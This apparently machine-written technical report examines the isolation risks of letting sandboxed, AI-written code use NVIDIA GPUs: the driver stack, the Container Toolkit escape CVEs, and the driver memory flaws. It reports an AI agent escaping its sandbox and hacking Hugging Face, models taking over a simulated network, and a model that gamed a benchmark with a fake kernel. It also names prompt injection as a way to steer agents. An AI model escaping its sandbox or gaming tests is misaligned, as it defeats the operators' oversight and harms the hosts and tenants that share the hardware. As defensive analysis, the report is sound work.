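# GPU access in sandboxes for model-written code: security and isolation risks

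## What a GPU adds to a sandbox for model-written code

A sandbox runs untrusted code while limiting what it can reach. Researchers and companies run AI-written programs in sandboxes because often no one reads the code first. The sandbox has to protect the host (the underlying machine and its operating system) and any other tenants, meaning users or workloads that share the hardware and do not trust one another.

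Most sandboxes control a program's use of the processor, main memory, files and the network. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the highly parallel processor that does most of the arithmetic in machine learning, does not fit this design well. It is almost a second computer, with its own memory and firmware, and it can read and write the host's memory directly. Programs reach it through a large driver that runs with full privilege in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Code that can use a GPU has some access to all of this. Most of the security research examines NVIDIA's GPUs, which dominate AI computing.

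### Why the code needs a GPU

Much of the demand for GPUs in sandboxes comes from agents, which are language models that write code, run it, read the output and decide what to do next. In *1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark of seven machine-learning tasks, the agent gets one NVIDIA A100 and has to choose a model architecture, write the training loop and produce a competitive model. *DeltaML-Bench* (2026) has 48 tasks built on published research repositories. Each task runs in a Docker container with one H100, where the agent can run shell commands and Python.

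Other agents write the programs that run on the GPU itself, called CUDA kernels after NVIDIA's programming platform. In *JustGoal*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked a general-purpose agent for faster versions of the kernels behind large language models. On NVIDIA's B200, its kernels were faster than those in the open-source libraries on 8 of the 10 operations compared, so there is a practical reason to let models do this work. In *CUDA Agent*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 6,000 such problems, with up to 200 turns of writing, compiling and testing in a GPU sandbox. This work is more demanding for security because the model decides what instructions the GPU executes, whereas a training script mostly calls libraries that NVIDIA and others wrote.

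GPU time is also expensive, so an operator who sees idle GPUs will be tempted to put several tenants on each one. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues, 2026) describes one agent run that used about $2 of model tokens and held four GPUs for 19 hours, worth about $520 at cloud prices. Across eight models, the GPUs sat idle 26% of the time. The study simulated the GPUs and picked tasks that bring out waste, so 26% is not a typical figure.

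### Why the code counts as untrusted

The simplest reason to sandbox model-written code is that it may be wrong, sometimes in ways that tests miss. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), a benchmark with hidden tests for model-written GPU programs, includes a case that Chen and colleagues cite. A model was asked for a program that replaces negative numbers with zero, but the one it wrote returned the input unchanged for the known test shapes. It appeared to run 374 times faster than the reference. Dai and colleagues expected worse than this, so they set file permissions to prevent their model from editing the scripts that graded it.

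An attacker can also steer the model through prompt injection, by planting instructions in a web page, file or package that the agent will read. Or the agent may invent the name of a software package and install malware that someone has published under that name. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), a paper on sandboxes for coding agents, concludes that the design should treat the agent itself as the adversary, regardless of why it turns hostile, and this seems right.

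The risk also depends on the model's skill. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes two OpenAI models that took over a hardened simulated company network in every completed run. Their safeguards were off, and no attack route had been planted for them to find. However, the network had no human defenders, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a router error gave the models a better start than intended. Sandboxes have also failed in practice. Prasakis cites an incident in which an OpenAI agent system chained several vulnerabilities, escaped its sandbox and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which no one had intended.

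Human review does little to offset these risks. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) logged 800 research runs that averaged 92 steps each without human intervention. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the agent was instructed to ask no questions and to work in a mode that skips permission prompts.

### Three kinds of sandbox

A program can do arithmetic in its own memory on its own, but for nearly everything else, such as opening a file or starting a process, it makes a system call, which is a request to the operating-system kernel. A flaw in the code that handles the request may let the program take over whatever runs that code. Sandboxes therefore differ most in what handles these calls.

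When a program runs in a container, the host's operating-system kernel handles its system calls. Linux features restrict which files, processes and devices the program can see, but the host and all its containers share that kernel.

A userspace kernel sits between the program and the host kernel. The main example is gVisor, which intercepts the program's system calls and handles them in an unprivileged process called the sentry. The sentry emulates Linux and makes a much smaller set of system calls to the host.

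A microVM is a virtual machine stripped down to start fast and emulate few devices. The program inside it runs on its own complete operating-system kernel, called the guest kernel. An attacker who takes over the guest kernel still has to break through the virtual machine monitor, the host process that runs the virtual machine.

*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) measured five products in their default settings. It counted the device files the program could see and checked whether the layer beneath the program ran under seccomp, a Linux filter that limits which system calls a process may make. It also counted how many of 14 features associated with known privilege-escalation or escape flaws the program could reach.

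| Product | Kind | What answers system calls | Device entries visible | Host system calls that seccomp allows | Features reachable, of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daytona | Container | Host's operating-system kernel | 268 | No filter | 11 |
| gVisor | Userspace kernel | Sentry | 15 | 84 | 5 |
| E2B | MicroVM | Guest's operating-system kernel | 128 | 55 | 7 |
| microsandbox | MicroVM | Guest's operating-system kernel | 116 | No filter | 11 |
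| Arrakis | MicroVM | Guest's operating-system kernel | 170 | Filter on 32 of 33 threads, size unknown | 12 |

A reachable feature is not necessarily exploitable, and part of Arrakis's score comes from a single device that it leaves open to the guest, the interface for running further virtual machines. Still, the microVMs' scores range from 7 to 12, which suggests that the type of sandbox determines what an attacker has to get through but is a weaker guide to how well a given product restricts access to such features.

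One of their probes sent ten generic commands to device files through ioctl, the system call that programs use to send device-specific commands to a driver. gVisor accepted three and rejected the rest as unsupported. The container also allowed only three, because its device rules kept the probe from opening 21 of the 25 files it tried. Both sandboxes therefore restrict device access by default, and using a GPU requires the access they deny. Giving a container access to the GPU also requires privileged set-up code on the host, which can have its own flaws.

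### One matrix multiplication, from Python to the GPU

CPUs have built-in modes that separate privileged from unprivileged code, but GPUs do not follow that model. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on attacks that begin in GPU memory, therefore defines a party as privileged on the GPU if it can do what the driver in the operating-system kernel can do, such as read any GPU memory or issue control commands. By that definition, privilege passes from one party to another several times during even a simple job, such as a sandboxed Python script multiplying two matrices on an NVIDIA GPU.

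Part of the GPU software runs inside the script's own unprivileged process. Python calls PyTorch, a machine-learning library, which calls cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix library of ready-made GPU programs. cuBLAS then calls the user-mode driver, the CUDA libraries that any GPU application loads. An attacker can alter or replace any of this code, so security checks placed in it give no protection.

The user-mode driver opens device files and sends commands to them as ioctls. *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), the design proposal for GPU support in gVisor, lists the files a CUDA program requires: one for overall control (`/dev/nvidiactl`), one for each GPU (`/dev/nvidia0` and upwards) and one for managed memory (`/dev/nvidia-uvm`). Each ioctl carries a command number and usually a pointer to a structure with the command's details.

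The kernel-mode driver runs with privileges in the operating-system kernel. It receives the ioctl and passes most commands to a large subsystem, the resource manager, which represents everything the script uses, including memory, as objects in a tree. The script refers to each object by a number. The driver allocates GPU memory for the matrices and sets up the address space in which the GPU program will run. By default, it also prevents one open control file from using objects created through another, which helps isolate applications from each other. With a container or gVisor, the driver runs in the host's kernel, where a flaw in it can compromise the whole host. A microVM that has a physical GPU to itself (passthrough) runs the driver in the guest.

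The GPU System Processor (GSP) is a small, privileged processor on the GPU that runs NVIDIA's firmware. It initialises and configures the GPU and manages its resources. The script cannot address the GSP directly and has to go through the kernel-mode driver.

**Between host memory and GPU memory (privileged set-up).** The two matrices start out in host memory. The GPU fetches them by direct memory access (DMA), in which a device reads or writes host memory without going through the processor. The driver can also pin pages of the script's own memory, fixing them in place so that the GPU can work on them directly. An unrestricted device could reach any of the host's memory this way, including the operating-system kernel's. The usual restriction is the IOMMU, hardware that checks a device's memory requests against a table of the memory that device may access. The kernel maintains the table and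 has to allow access to the buffers through which the driver and the GPU exchange messages.

The GPU program now runs as unprivileged code on the GPU's cores and multiplies the matrices. It uses virtual addresses, and the GPU hardware performs the privileged step of translating them into physical addresses using the GPU page tables. Each process has its own set of tables, which the driver writes and the GPU program is not supposed to be able to change. The tables are stored in GPU memory alongside the tenants' data. Each entry contains a physical location and a few flags, and two of its bits determine whether the page is in GPU memory or host memory. The page tables therefore keep GPU processes separate and control which host memory a GPU program can address.

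The result returns to the host by DMA, and Python prints it.

A script can avoid the explicit copies by using Unified Virtual Memory (UVM), NVIDIA's system for moving pages between host and GPU memory automatically. The CPU and GPU then share one set of addresses. When either accesses a page in the other's memory, a page fault occurs and the driver moves the page. If GPU memory fills up, the driver moves the least recently used pages back to the host. UVM has its own device file and kernel module, so a sandbox that supports it exposes more privileged code.

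### Traffic that system calls do not carry

Setting up this job takes a series of ioctls, but the matrices mostly do not pass through them. According to gVisor's proposal, applications generally read and write their data in memory that the driver has mapped for them. To get such a mapping, the program opens a new device file, sends an ioctl that attaches a description of the wanted memory to that file, and then asks the operating system to map the file into its address space. The program can then access the device memory with ordinary load and store instructions. Programs also map some device memory for control purposes, which lets them give the GPU new work without making a system call for every launch.

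A sandbox that watches system calls can record that a mapping exists and how large it is, but not what passes through it. UVM is even harder to monitor because page faults on the GPU trigger data movement, and gVisor's sentry cannot intercept those faults. gVisor's designers therefore concluded that they had to map the real UVM device into the application.

A seccomp filter can check an ioctl's command number against a list, but it cannot read the structure that the call's pointer refers to. In NVIDIA's driver, that structure often determines what the call does, such as which class of object to create. One command number, for control operations, covers a second set of commands specified in the structure. A filter that allows that number allows all of them, unless something else checks the structure first.

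None of this is a vulnerability in itself. Ordinary programs also write to their own memory without system calls, and the processor's page tables confine them. With a GPU, the confinement comes from the GPU page tables, the kernel-mode driver, the firmware and the IOMMU, all of which are outside the mechanisms that a container or gVisor provides. gVisor's proposal lists as a non-goal any isolation between GPU workloads beyond what the driver and hardware already provide.

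### What the attacker can do

A reasonable threat model for this arrangement lets the attacker run any unprivileged program inside the sandbox and any program on the GPU. It should not limit the attacker to well-behaved CUDA applications, because the user-mode driver runs in the attacker's own process and a hostile program can send ioctls that NVIDIA's libraries never would. "Unprivileged" here means without privileges on the host. Inside a microVM, the attacker may have full control of the guest kernel, as Prasakis assumes.

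Lin and colleagues similarly assume an attacker who can run user-level CUDA code and knows which GPU model it runs on. Andronchik and Lokhmakov consider a narrower case, in which one operator runs untrusted code on trusted infrastructure. They exclude both side channels (unintended signals, such as timing, that reveal what another tenant is doing) and attacks between tenants. Their measurements are therefore useful for judging escape to the host, but they cannot support a claim that two customers are safe on one GPU.

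An attacker may want to read the host's memory or run code in its operating-system kernel. The target may instead be another tenant, whose model weights or cryptographic keys pass through the same GPU memory. How exposed that tenant is depends on whether the operator has tenants take turns on the GPU, runs several processes at once or partitions the hardware. An attacker may also only want to deny service, by hanging the GPU, crashing the host or using up memory that others need. Of these harms, only loss of availability requires neither skill nor intent, because faulty code can cause it by accident.

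## Putting the GPU into a container

A container has no access to the host's GPU by default, so a program has to add the GPU each time a container starts. On NVIDIA systems this is usually the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, an open-source set of tools for Docker, Kubernetes and other container software. Part of the toolkit runs as root on the host before the container's restrictions are fully in force. The toolkit's best-documented flaws let an attacker take over the host at this stage, without running anything on the GPU.

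### How a container starts with a GPU

A container starts from an image, a package that holds its files and some settings, such as environment variables. Wiz, a cloud security company, traced how Docker starts a container. Docker turns the user's request into a configuration and passes it to containerd, which manages containers and calls a program named runc to create them. When the toolkit is installed, one of NVIDIA's programs runs before runc and adds a hook to the configuration. A hook is a program that runc must run at a set point during start-up.

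runc sets up the container's separate view of the system and then runs the hook. Working from the host, the hook mounts the GPU's device files, driver libraries and some tools into the container, so that they appear among its own files. Only then does runc apply the remaining restrictions and start the program that the image specifies.

The libraries come from the host because the user-mode driver generally has to match the kernel-mode driver. An environment variable in the container's settings determines which sets of libraries the toolkit mounts. For example, CUDA needs the compute set, and the Vulkan graphics system needs the graphics set. gVisor's *GPU Support* warns that each additional set exposes more of the host's driver, and gVisor allows only compute and basic utilities by default. The container also needs permission to use the device files. *Container NVIDIA GPU*, by ssup2, lists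 seven device files on a machine with four GPUs.

The hook is risky because it has root privileges on the host and works on files that the image's author chose. If it mishandles one of those files, it may act on the host's filesystem instead of the container's.

A newer method, the Container Device Interface (CDI), uses a standard file that describes what a container needs to use a device. According to NVIDIA's *Support for Container Device Interface*, machines that use only CDI do not need the runtime hook. However, a CDI file can specify other hooks, which also run on the host.

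### The 2024 flaw and its incomplete repair

Wiz found the first of the major flaws, CVE-2024-0132, in September 2024. It involves a compatibility feature that mounted an image's own copies of some CUDA libraries, if it had any, into the container's main library directory. The toolkit first searched the image for files with suitable names and worked out a plain path for each. Later, it mounted those paths one after another.

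The toolkit did not check that each match was an ordinary file, so an image could supply a directory instead. It also did not recheck paths before using them. One mount could therefore change the directory from which the toolkit took the next item. A path that had led to a harmless file could then lead outside the container through a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another location). This is called a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, because what the path leads to can change between the check and the use.

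As a result, the host's whole filesystem appeared inside the container. It was read-only, but programs in the container could still connect to the sockets where host services receive requests. Wiz connected to Docker's socket, used it to start a second container with full privileges, and gained control of the host.

An attacker who successfully exploits CVE-2024-0132 can take over the host. OSV's *CVE-2024-0132* (2024) says the attack requires a specially crafted image and a host running version 1.16.1 or earlier of the NVIDIA Container Toolkit in its default configuration without CDI. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024) adds that the flaw also affects NVIDIA's GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit on Kubernetes clusters, up to version 24.6.1. OSV lists a severity score of 8.3 out of 10, or "high", on the assumption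 that the attack is difficult and that a user has to take some action, while SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Security Flaw Exposes Cloud AI Systems to Host Takeover* gives 9, or "critical".

The flaw also affected gVisor, because the faulty mount happens before the program starts and gVisor controls what a program does once it is running. Wiz confirmed that the flaw could bring the host's files into a gVisor sandbox, although the last step of the attack, which uses Docker's socket, needed adjustments on some Linux distributions.

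Wiz also found vulnerable cloud providers, and in some cases could have taken over a Kubernetes cluster shared by several customers. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben Sasson and Riancho, 2025) describes work with Replicate and DigitalOcean to fix the problem on their services.

NVIDIA released a fix in version 1.16.2, but its security team then found that the fix was incomplete. The remaining flaw is CVE-2025-23359, which NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) of 11 February describes as another time-of-check to time-of-use flaw in the default configuration. Version 1.17.4 fixes both flaws. Wiz also advises operators not to turn off the setting that stops the toolkit from mounting an image's own libraries.

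### A hook that inherits the image's settings

Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a simpler flaw, CVE-2025-23266, which NVIDIA disclosed in July 2025. The toolkit also registers a second type of hook, which inherits the image's environment variables unless the hook's configuration prevents it. One of these hooks enables the image's CUDA compatibility libraries and runs as a privileged process on the host.

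Some environment variables make Linux load extra code into a program when it starts. An image could set one of these variables to make the hook load a library from the image. The attacker's code then ran as root on the host before the container had finished starting, without needing a race condition or memory corruption.

CDI, which had protected hosts from the 2024 flaw, did not protect them from this one. The new flaw affects CDI users on every version up to 1.17.7, but affects the toolkit's older mode only in versions 1.17.5 to 1.17.7. The older mode therefore became vulnerable one release after the repair in 1.17.4. The hook does much the same job as the feature that the repair restricted, so the new flaw was probably a side effect of replacing that feature.

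INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23266*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, confirms the severity score of 9.0 that Wiz reports. According to SC Media, Wiz estimates that about 37% of cloud environments could be vulnerable, based on more than 100,000 environments. The estimate does not measure how many of those environments accepted images from strangers. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, that found no exploitation, but CISA made it only three days after the disclosure. Operators can upgrade to version 1.17.8 or disable the hook.

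Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) reproduces NVIDIA's record of another time-of-check to time-of-use flaw in the toolkit, published on 1 July 2026 with a score of 8.5. The flaw affects versions up to 1.19.0, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists 1.19.1 as the fixed version. It is unclear from the public descriptions whether the attacker needs to control the image. This is the toolkit's third flaw of this type in less than two years, so operators should expect more.

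### Who controls the image

The flaws of 2024 and 2025 depend on the attacker controlling the image or its settings. If an operator starts every sandbox from the same trusted image and the agent only runs code inside it, the agent cannot use these flaws, because the hooks finish before any model-written code runs.

An agent that builds images, however, meets the condition if the host starts the resulting container under a vulnerable toolkit. The agent may write the build instructions, choose a base image from a public repository, or submit a container to a cluster. It need not be hostile, because a prompt injection or a malicious base image could have the same effect. Wiz notes that the host does not have to be reachable from the internet. An attacker could trick a developer, tamper with an image repository, or be a customer of a service that accepts images.

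Some arrangements fall in between. An operator might save a sandbox's filesystem and start new containers from it later, so files the agent wrote become part of the image. Restarting a stopped container could have a similar effect, because the hooks run again on files the agent may have changed. This is inferred from how start-up works, and Wiz's reports do not describe a test of it. Saved files alone would not be enough to exploit CVE-2025-23266, which requires control of the environment variables.

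Wiz recommends at least one barrier stronger than a container, such as a virtual machine. This seems right for any service that lets agents or customers supply images. When the toolkit runs inside a virtual machine, an attacker who exploits it gains control only of the guest.

### Rules relaxed for CUDA

Upgrading the toolkit fixes its known flaws. But GPU support can also require lasting changes to the rules that confine a running program, because CUDA does things that many sandboxes forbid.

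Union, whose platform runs AI workflows, uses an unprivileged user namespace as its default sandbox on remote machines. This Linux feature lets a process appear to be root inside the sandbox while remaining an ordinary user outside it. According to Union's *GPU*, CUDA does not initialise there, even though the device files are visible and NVIDIA's monitoring tool works, so Union's GPU sandboxes have to use a different backend, bubblewrap.

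Bubblewrap has a mixed effect on security. According to Union's *Security model*, it is stronger than the default backend because it gives the program a fresh root filesystem, whereas the default backend shares the filesystem of the surrounding pod (the Kubernetes unit that holds the container). However, bubblewrap requires the pod to have `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, a broad Linux privilege that includes mounting filesystems, and to run without its usual AppArmor profile, which restricts what programs may do. The model-written code does not receive that privilege, but if it escapes from bubblewrap, it lands in a pod with fewer restrictions than usual. Union recommends running the pod under gVisor when the code is untrusted.

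OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source sandbox for agents, runs the agent as an unprivileged user, sends network traffic through a proxy, blocks certain system calls with seccomp and restricts file access with Landlock, a security feature of the Linux kernel. Its `--gpu` option adds the GPU and requires the Container Toolkit on the host, according to OpenShell's page on PyPI, the Python package index. OpenShell uses CDI where available and otherwise requests all the host's GPUs through Docker. An OpenShell sandbox with a GPU therefore depends on the toolkit's security as well as its own.

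One disputed rule blocks `memfd_create`, a system call that creates a file in memory. An attacker can run a program from such a file without writing it to disk, which helps the program get around file restrictions. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* lists the call among those that OpenShell always blocks. A user of versions 0.0.53 and 0.0.54 found that CUDA failed to initialise, blamed this block, and proposed allowing the call only with a flag that makes the new file non-executable. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Introduction of non-executable mfd*, a program cannot make the file executable later. A seccomp filter could enforce the proposed rule because the flag, unlike the details of a GPU ioctl, is a direct argument of the call.

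`memfd_create` may not be the whole explanation. CUDA also writes the names of its threads to `/proc`, a directory through which Linux exposes information and settings for processes and the operating-system kernel. elezar's *fix(sandbox): restore GPU filesystem baseline* (2026), an early draft of a fix by an NVIDIA developer, got a basic CUDA program to run by relaxing file access, with no change to `memfd_create`. When the exception for `/proc` was too narrow, CUDA failed with the same error number the user had reported. Perhaps only some CUDA programs need `memfd_create`, or the user may have misidentified the cause.

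The draft allowed GPU sandboxes to write to existing files in `/proc` but kept the directory read-only in the policy. On 3 June, the project merged a broader change, elezar's *fix(sandbox): restore GPU procfs baseline* (2026). OpenShell now makes `/proc` fully readable and writable whenever a user requests a GPU, even if the user's policy lists it as read-only, as the example in NVIDIA's *Policy Schema* does. The developer put off letting users state explicitly what access they want until a later change.

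The direct danger is probably small, since the agent is not root and ordinary file permissions still apply. But the change contradicts what NVIDIA tells users. Eight days after the merge, NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime enables GPU passthrough for an agent* (2026) stated that the GPU option "does not modify or relax any aspect of the declared policy". An operator who relied on this would misunderstand what the sandbox permits.

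GPU support may also discourage operators from adding protections. On Kubernetes, OpenShell can use user namespaces so that an attacker who escapes the container has only an unprivileged account on the host. The feature is off by default, and NVIDIA has not verified that its Kubernetes software for GPUs works with it. NVIDIA's security guidance recommends using the feature on clusters without GPUs and testing it separately on clusters with them.

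### OpenShell's own flaws

On 25 August 2026 NVIDIA disclosed a group of flaws in OpenShell that appear to have nothing to do with the GPU. Two have a severity score of 9.9, and both affect versions up to 0.0.33. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026) reproduces NVIDIA's record of the first, a sandbox escape. It results from an uncontrolled search path, meaning that a program looks for files it needs in places an attacker can influence. This resembles the toolkit's 2025 flaw, in which a privileged hook loaded a library supplied by the attacker. The second, described in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65083* (2026), is an incomplete list of forbidden inputs in the interface that creates sandboxes.

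The less severe flaws include a way around the network policy, which CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-65092* (2026) scores at 8.5, and a command injection in the code that runs commands inside a sandbox, which Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-65086* scores at 6.8. Another flaw, described in OSV's *CVE-2026-65091* (2026), allowed a malicious gateway (the server that manages the sandboxes) to inject commands. None of these descriptions mentions the GPU, so operators who ran OpenShell without one may also have been vulnerable.

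### NVIDIA's claim about the GPU device

NVIDIA's strongest assurance is that an agent with a GPU "cannot escalate privileges through the GPU device" (*What is the best way to give a sandboxed agent GPU access*, 2026). It bases this on OpenShell's other controls, namely the unprivileged account, Landlock and the network proxy. Union similarly says that its GPU sandboxes have no broader access to the host than those without a GPU.

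None of these controls inspects the commands that a program sends to the GPU driver. OpenShell does not block the ioctl system call, and could not, because CUDA needs it. In a Docker sandbox, the commands go to the driver in the host's kernel, and neither Landlock nor an unprivileged account can restrain an attacker who exploits a flaw there. Researchers have found such flaws, and Lin and colleagues' GPUBreach attack uses the driver to get from GPU memory to the host.

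NVIDIA's claim is therefore too strong for containers, since it holds only if the driver has no flaw that the agent can exploit. NVIDIA's *Sandbox Compute Drivers* describes a microVM option in OpenShell that uses QEMU, a full virtual machine monitor, for sandboxes with GPUs on Linux. This puts the driver that the agent uses inside the guest, but operators have to select this option themselves.

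## The GPU driver inside the operating-system kernel

The kernel-mode driver in the host's operating-system kernel processes a container's GPU commands, so the host's safety depends largely on how well this driver handles hostile input. A CUDA program needs access to only a few device files, but these expose a great deal of driver code. NVIDIA fixes flaws in that code several times a year.

### Two modules behind the device files

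According to gVisor's design proposal, the Linux kernel module `nvidia.ko`, which contains the resource manager, handles both the control file (`/dev/nvidiactl`) and the files for individual GPUs (`/dev/nvidia0` and upwards). The managed-memory file, `/dev/nvidia-uvm`, has its own module, `nvidia-uvm.ko`, with its own ioctls. The two modules are only partly separate, because `nvidia-uvm.ko` calls functions in `nvidia.ko`.

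gVisor's designers listed the commands that a minimal CUDA program sends, and found 14 ioctls for the main module. Fourteen commands would be easy to review if each did one thing. Several of them, however, are general-purpose commands that lead to very different code depending on the data the program supplies.

The ioctl `NV_ESC_RM_ALLOC` creates an object in the resource manager. The program specifies a class, such as a type of memory, and the driver looks up which internal structure to build and what set-up data the class takes. Each class has its own code for reading that data, so this one ioctl exposes a separate routine for every class that an unprivileged program may create.

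Another general-purpose command, `NV_ESC_RM_CONTROL`, performs an operation on an existing object, which the program identifies by its number, or handle. This is the ioctl mentioned earlier that carries a second set of commands. The minimal CUDA program used at least a dozen of these inner commands, including ones that read the driver's version, list the attached GPUs and set the rules for how a program shares its objects.

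A command's effect also depends on the objects that earlier commands created, changed or deleted. Testers therefore have to try sequences of commands, and a flaw may appear only in a sequence that NVIDIA's own libraries never produce. NVIDIA does not guarantee that the interface will stay the same between driver versions, so a review of one version may not apply to the next.

### How the driver separates its clients

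By default, a program cannot use objects that another program created through a different control file, even if it guesses their handles. The driver allows exceptions so that programs can share GPU memory, and one of the 14 ioctls duplicates objects.

This separation consists of checks in the driver's own code, and it fails if a check is missing. *SB2026051922* (2026), Cybersecurity Help's list of the flaws NVIDIA fixed in May 2026, classifies one of them, CVE-2026-24190, as missing authorization. It let a local user gain improper access to GPU resources. gVisor's designers suggested that the sentry could track every object itself and reject invalid handles if the driver's isolation proved inadequate.

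Memory-safety errors are more dangerous because they can defeat the checks even when every check is in place. NVIDIA wrote the driver's modules mainly in C, which does not stop a program from writing past the end of a buffer (an out-of-bounds write) or using memory after releasing it (a use-after-free). In an ordinary program, the damage stays within one process, but the driver shares its memory with the rest of the kernel. That memory includes the records of which user each process runs as and which restrictions apply to it, so an attacker who can read and write it can remove the container's restrictions.

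### From an unprivileged process to kernel memory

Quarkslab, a French security company, has published details of two flaws it found in NVIDIA's Linux driver by manually examining how the driver allocates and manages memory. An unprivileged process could combine the flaws to read and write the operating-system kernel's memory. NVIDIA fixed both in October 2025.

CVE-2025-23300 is a bug in one of the managed-memory module's ioctls, which maps memory allocated by the main module into Unified Virtual Memory. Most such memory belongs to a particular GPU, but the main module can also create memory that belongs to none, leaving the field that identifies the GPU empty. The driver used this field without checking whether it was empty. When such an error occurs, Linux kills the process that made the request and tries to keep the rest of the system running.

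On its own, this flaw mainly disrupts service. The killed process was holding several of the driver's locks, so most later calls to the driver hang. On a shared host, one tenant could use the flaw to stop the other tenants' GPU work. NVIDIA's fix makes the driver skip the steps that require a GPU when the memory does not belong to a GPU.

CVE-2025-23280 makes the crash more serious because the crash leaves the driver with a pointer to freed memory. While handling certain requests, the driver stored a record of the current thread on that thread's stack, the temporary working memory for the request. It also added a pointer to the record to a data structure shared by all requests, and removed the pointer when the request finished. If the request crashed midway, the pointer remained, but Linux still freed the stack and could reuse its memory. The driver then followed the pointer the next time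 a program opened a GPU's device file.

NVIDIA added a safer way to store the record, in memory that Linux does not free with the stack. However, Quarkslab found that NVIDIA used it only in the function where the first flaw caused the crash. Other functions still store the record on the stack, so a different crash in one of them might reopen the problem, although Quarkslab did not test this. Operators should therefore be cautious about dismissing a driver flaw because it is listed only as denial of service.

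Quarkslab demonstrated the attack on an Ubuntu laptop, partly by using the webcam driver to control how the operating-system kernel arranged its memory. A cloud sandbox would not normally expose a webcam, so the demonstration would not work there unchanged. Triggering the two flaws required access only to NVIDIA's device files, which a container has to expose for CUDA to work.

### The flaws of May 2026

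Press reports disagree about how many flaws NVIDIA's May 2026 release covers. finanzen.at's *Grafikkartentreiber von Nvidia unter Linux und Windows angreifbar* (2026) gives 13 driver flaws, while TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* gives 14 in total. Cybersecurity Help lists 15, of which 13 are in the display driver and two are in the software that divides a GPU between virtual machines. So 13 is the right count for the driver, and TechRadar's total of 14 appears to be a mistake.

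NVIDIA gave CVE-2026-24187 the highest severity score, 8.8 out of 10, as recorded in MITRE's *CVE-2026-24187* (2026). The UAE Cyber Security Council's *Security Updates-NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers and vGPU Software* (2026) lists the next four flaws at 7.8. The standard formula would also give CVE-2026-24187 a 7.8 if NVIDIA had not marked it as able to affect components beyond the one that contains the flaw.

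Tenable's *NVIDIA Linux GPU Display Driver (May 2026)* (2026) lists 12 of the 13 driver flaws as affecting Linux. The remaining flaw, CVE-2026-24191, is a timing flaw in the Windows driver. The table shows the Linux flaws, some of which also affect Windows. The scores come from the UAE Cyber Security Council, and the "medium" ratings come from ASCII.jp's *NVIDIAのGPUドライバーに脆弱性 最新版へアップデートを*.

| Flaw | Error | Most serious effect listed | Severity |
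|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-24187 | Use-after-free | Code execution | 8.8 |
| CVE-2026-24190 | Missing authorization | Code execution | 7.8 |
| CVE-2026-24192 | Faulty number conversion that overflows a buffer | Code execution | 7.8 |
| CVE-2026-24193 | Out-of-bounds write | Code execution | 7.8 |
| CVE-2026-24194 | Sources disagree | Code execution or denial of service | 7.1 |
| CVE-2026-24195 | Poor input checking in managed memory | Denial of service | 7.1 |
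| CVE-2026-24196 | Out-of-bounds read | Disclosure of information | 7.1 |
| CVE-2026-24182 | Lock not released | Denial of service | Medium |
| CVE-2026-24197 | Unsafe defaults when GPU partitions change | Denial of service | Medium |
| CVE-2026-24198 | Race condition | Limited disclosure, tampering | Medium |
| CVE-2026-24199 | Race condition | Denial of service | Medium |
| CVE-2025-33221 | Wrong permissions on a resource | Tampering | Medium |

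Sources disagree about CVE-2026-24194. The UAE Cyber Security Council and Cybersecurity Help describe poor input checking in managed memory that leads to denial of service. The official description, which stack.watch's *Privilege Escalation via Improper Permission in NVIDIA Display Driver (Linux)* (2026) reproduces, gives faulty permission handling as the cause and lists privilege escalation and code execution among the possible effects. ASCII.jp also groups the CVE with the code-execution flaws. The official description appeared a week after the advisories, so operators should probably assume that the more serious description is correct.

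An unprivileged process in a sandbox could reach 11 of the 12 by Cybersecurity Help's scoring, under which all except CVE-2026-24198 require only an ordinary user's privileges. However, Tenable's change log *NVIDIA Linux GPUディスプレイドライバー(2026年5月)* (2026) scores CVE-2025-33221 as requiring high privileges too, which would leave 10. Four or five of these could lead to code execution, depending on which description of CVE-2026-24194 is right.

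These figures are upper limits for a sandbox, because an ordinary user on a Linux machine can usually do more than a sandboxed process can. CVE-2026-24197 involves reconfiguring GPU partitions, which is normally the operator's job, and attacks on managed memory require access to the managed-memory device file. A more exact count would require knowing which ioctl and object class each flaw involves, and these descriptions do not include those details. gVisor's designers had the same difficulty in 2023, when they could not work out how many of NVIDIA's past flaws their own checks would have stopped.

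The operator of a sandbox for model-written code should pay more attention to the privileges a flaw requires and the effects it can have than to its severity rating. Cybersecurity Help rates all 15 flaws "low", and Tenable lowered its overall rating for the Linux driver from "high" to "medium" in June. But severity scores are generally lower if the attacker must already be able to run code on the machine, and such a sandbox gives the attacker that ability. OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for research, similarly considered the Linux driver's flaws the most relevant to its own systems, although NVIDIA had also fixed flaws in two of its programs for running AI models.

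There was no known exploitation of CVE-2026-24187 when CISA assessed it on 26 May, the day NVIDIA's record appeared.

### The jump in September

The next release with detailed figures was far larger. NVIDIA disclosed 114 flaws on 30 September 2026, 98 of them in the display driver, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026). The article lists 63 of the 98 as high severity and 35 as medium. The flaws are in the kernel-mode code and firmware, among other places, and include out-of-bounds reads and writes, use-after-free errors, integer overflows and access-control failures.

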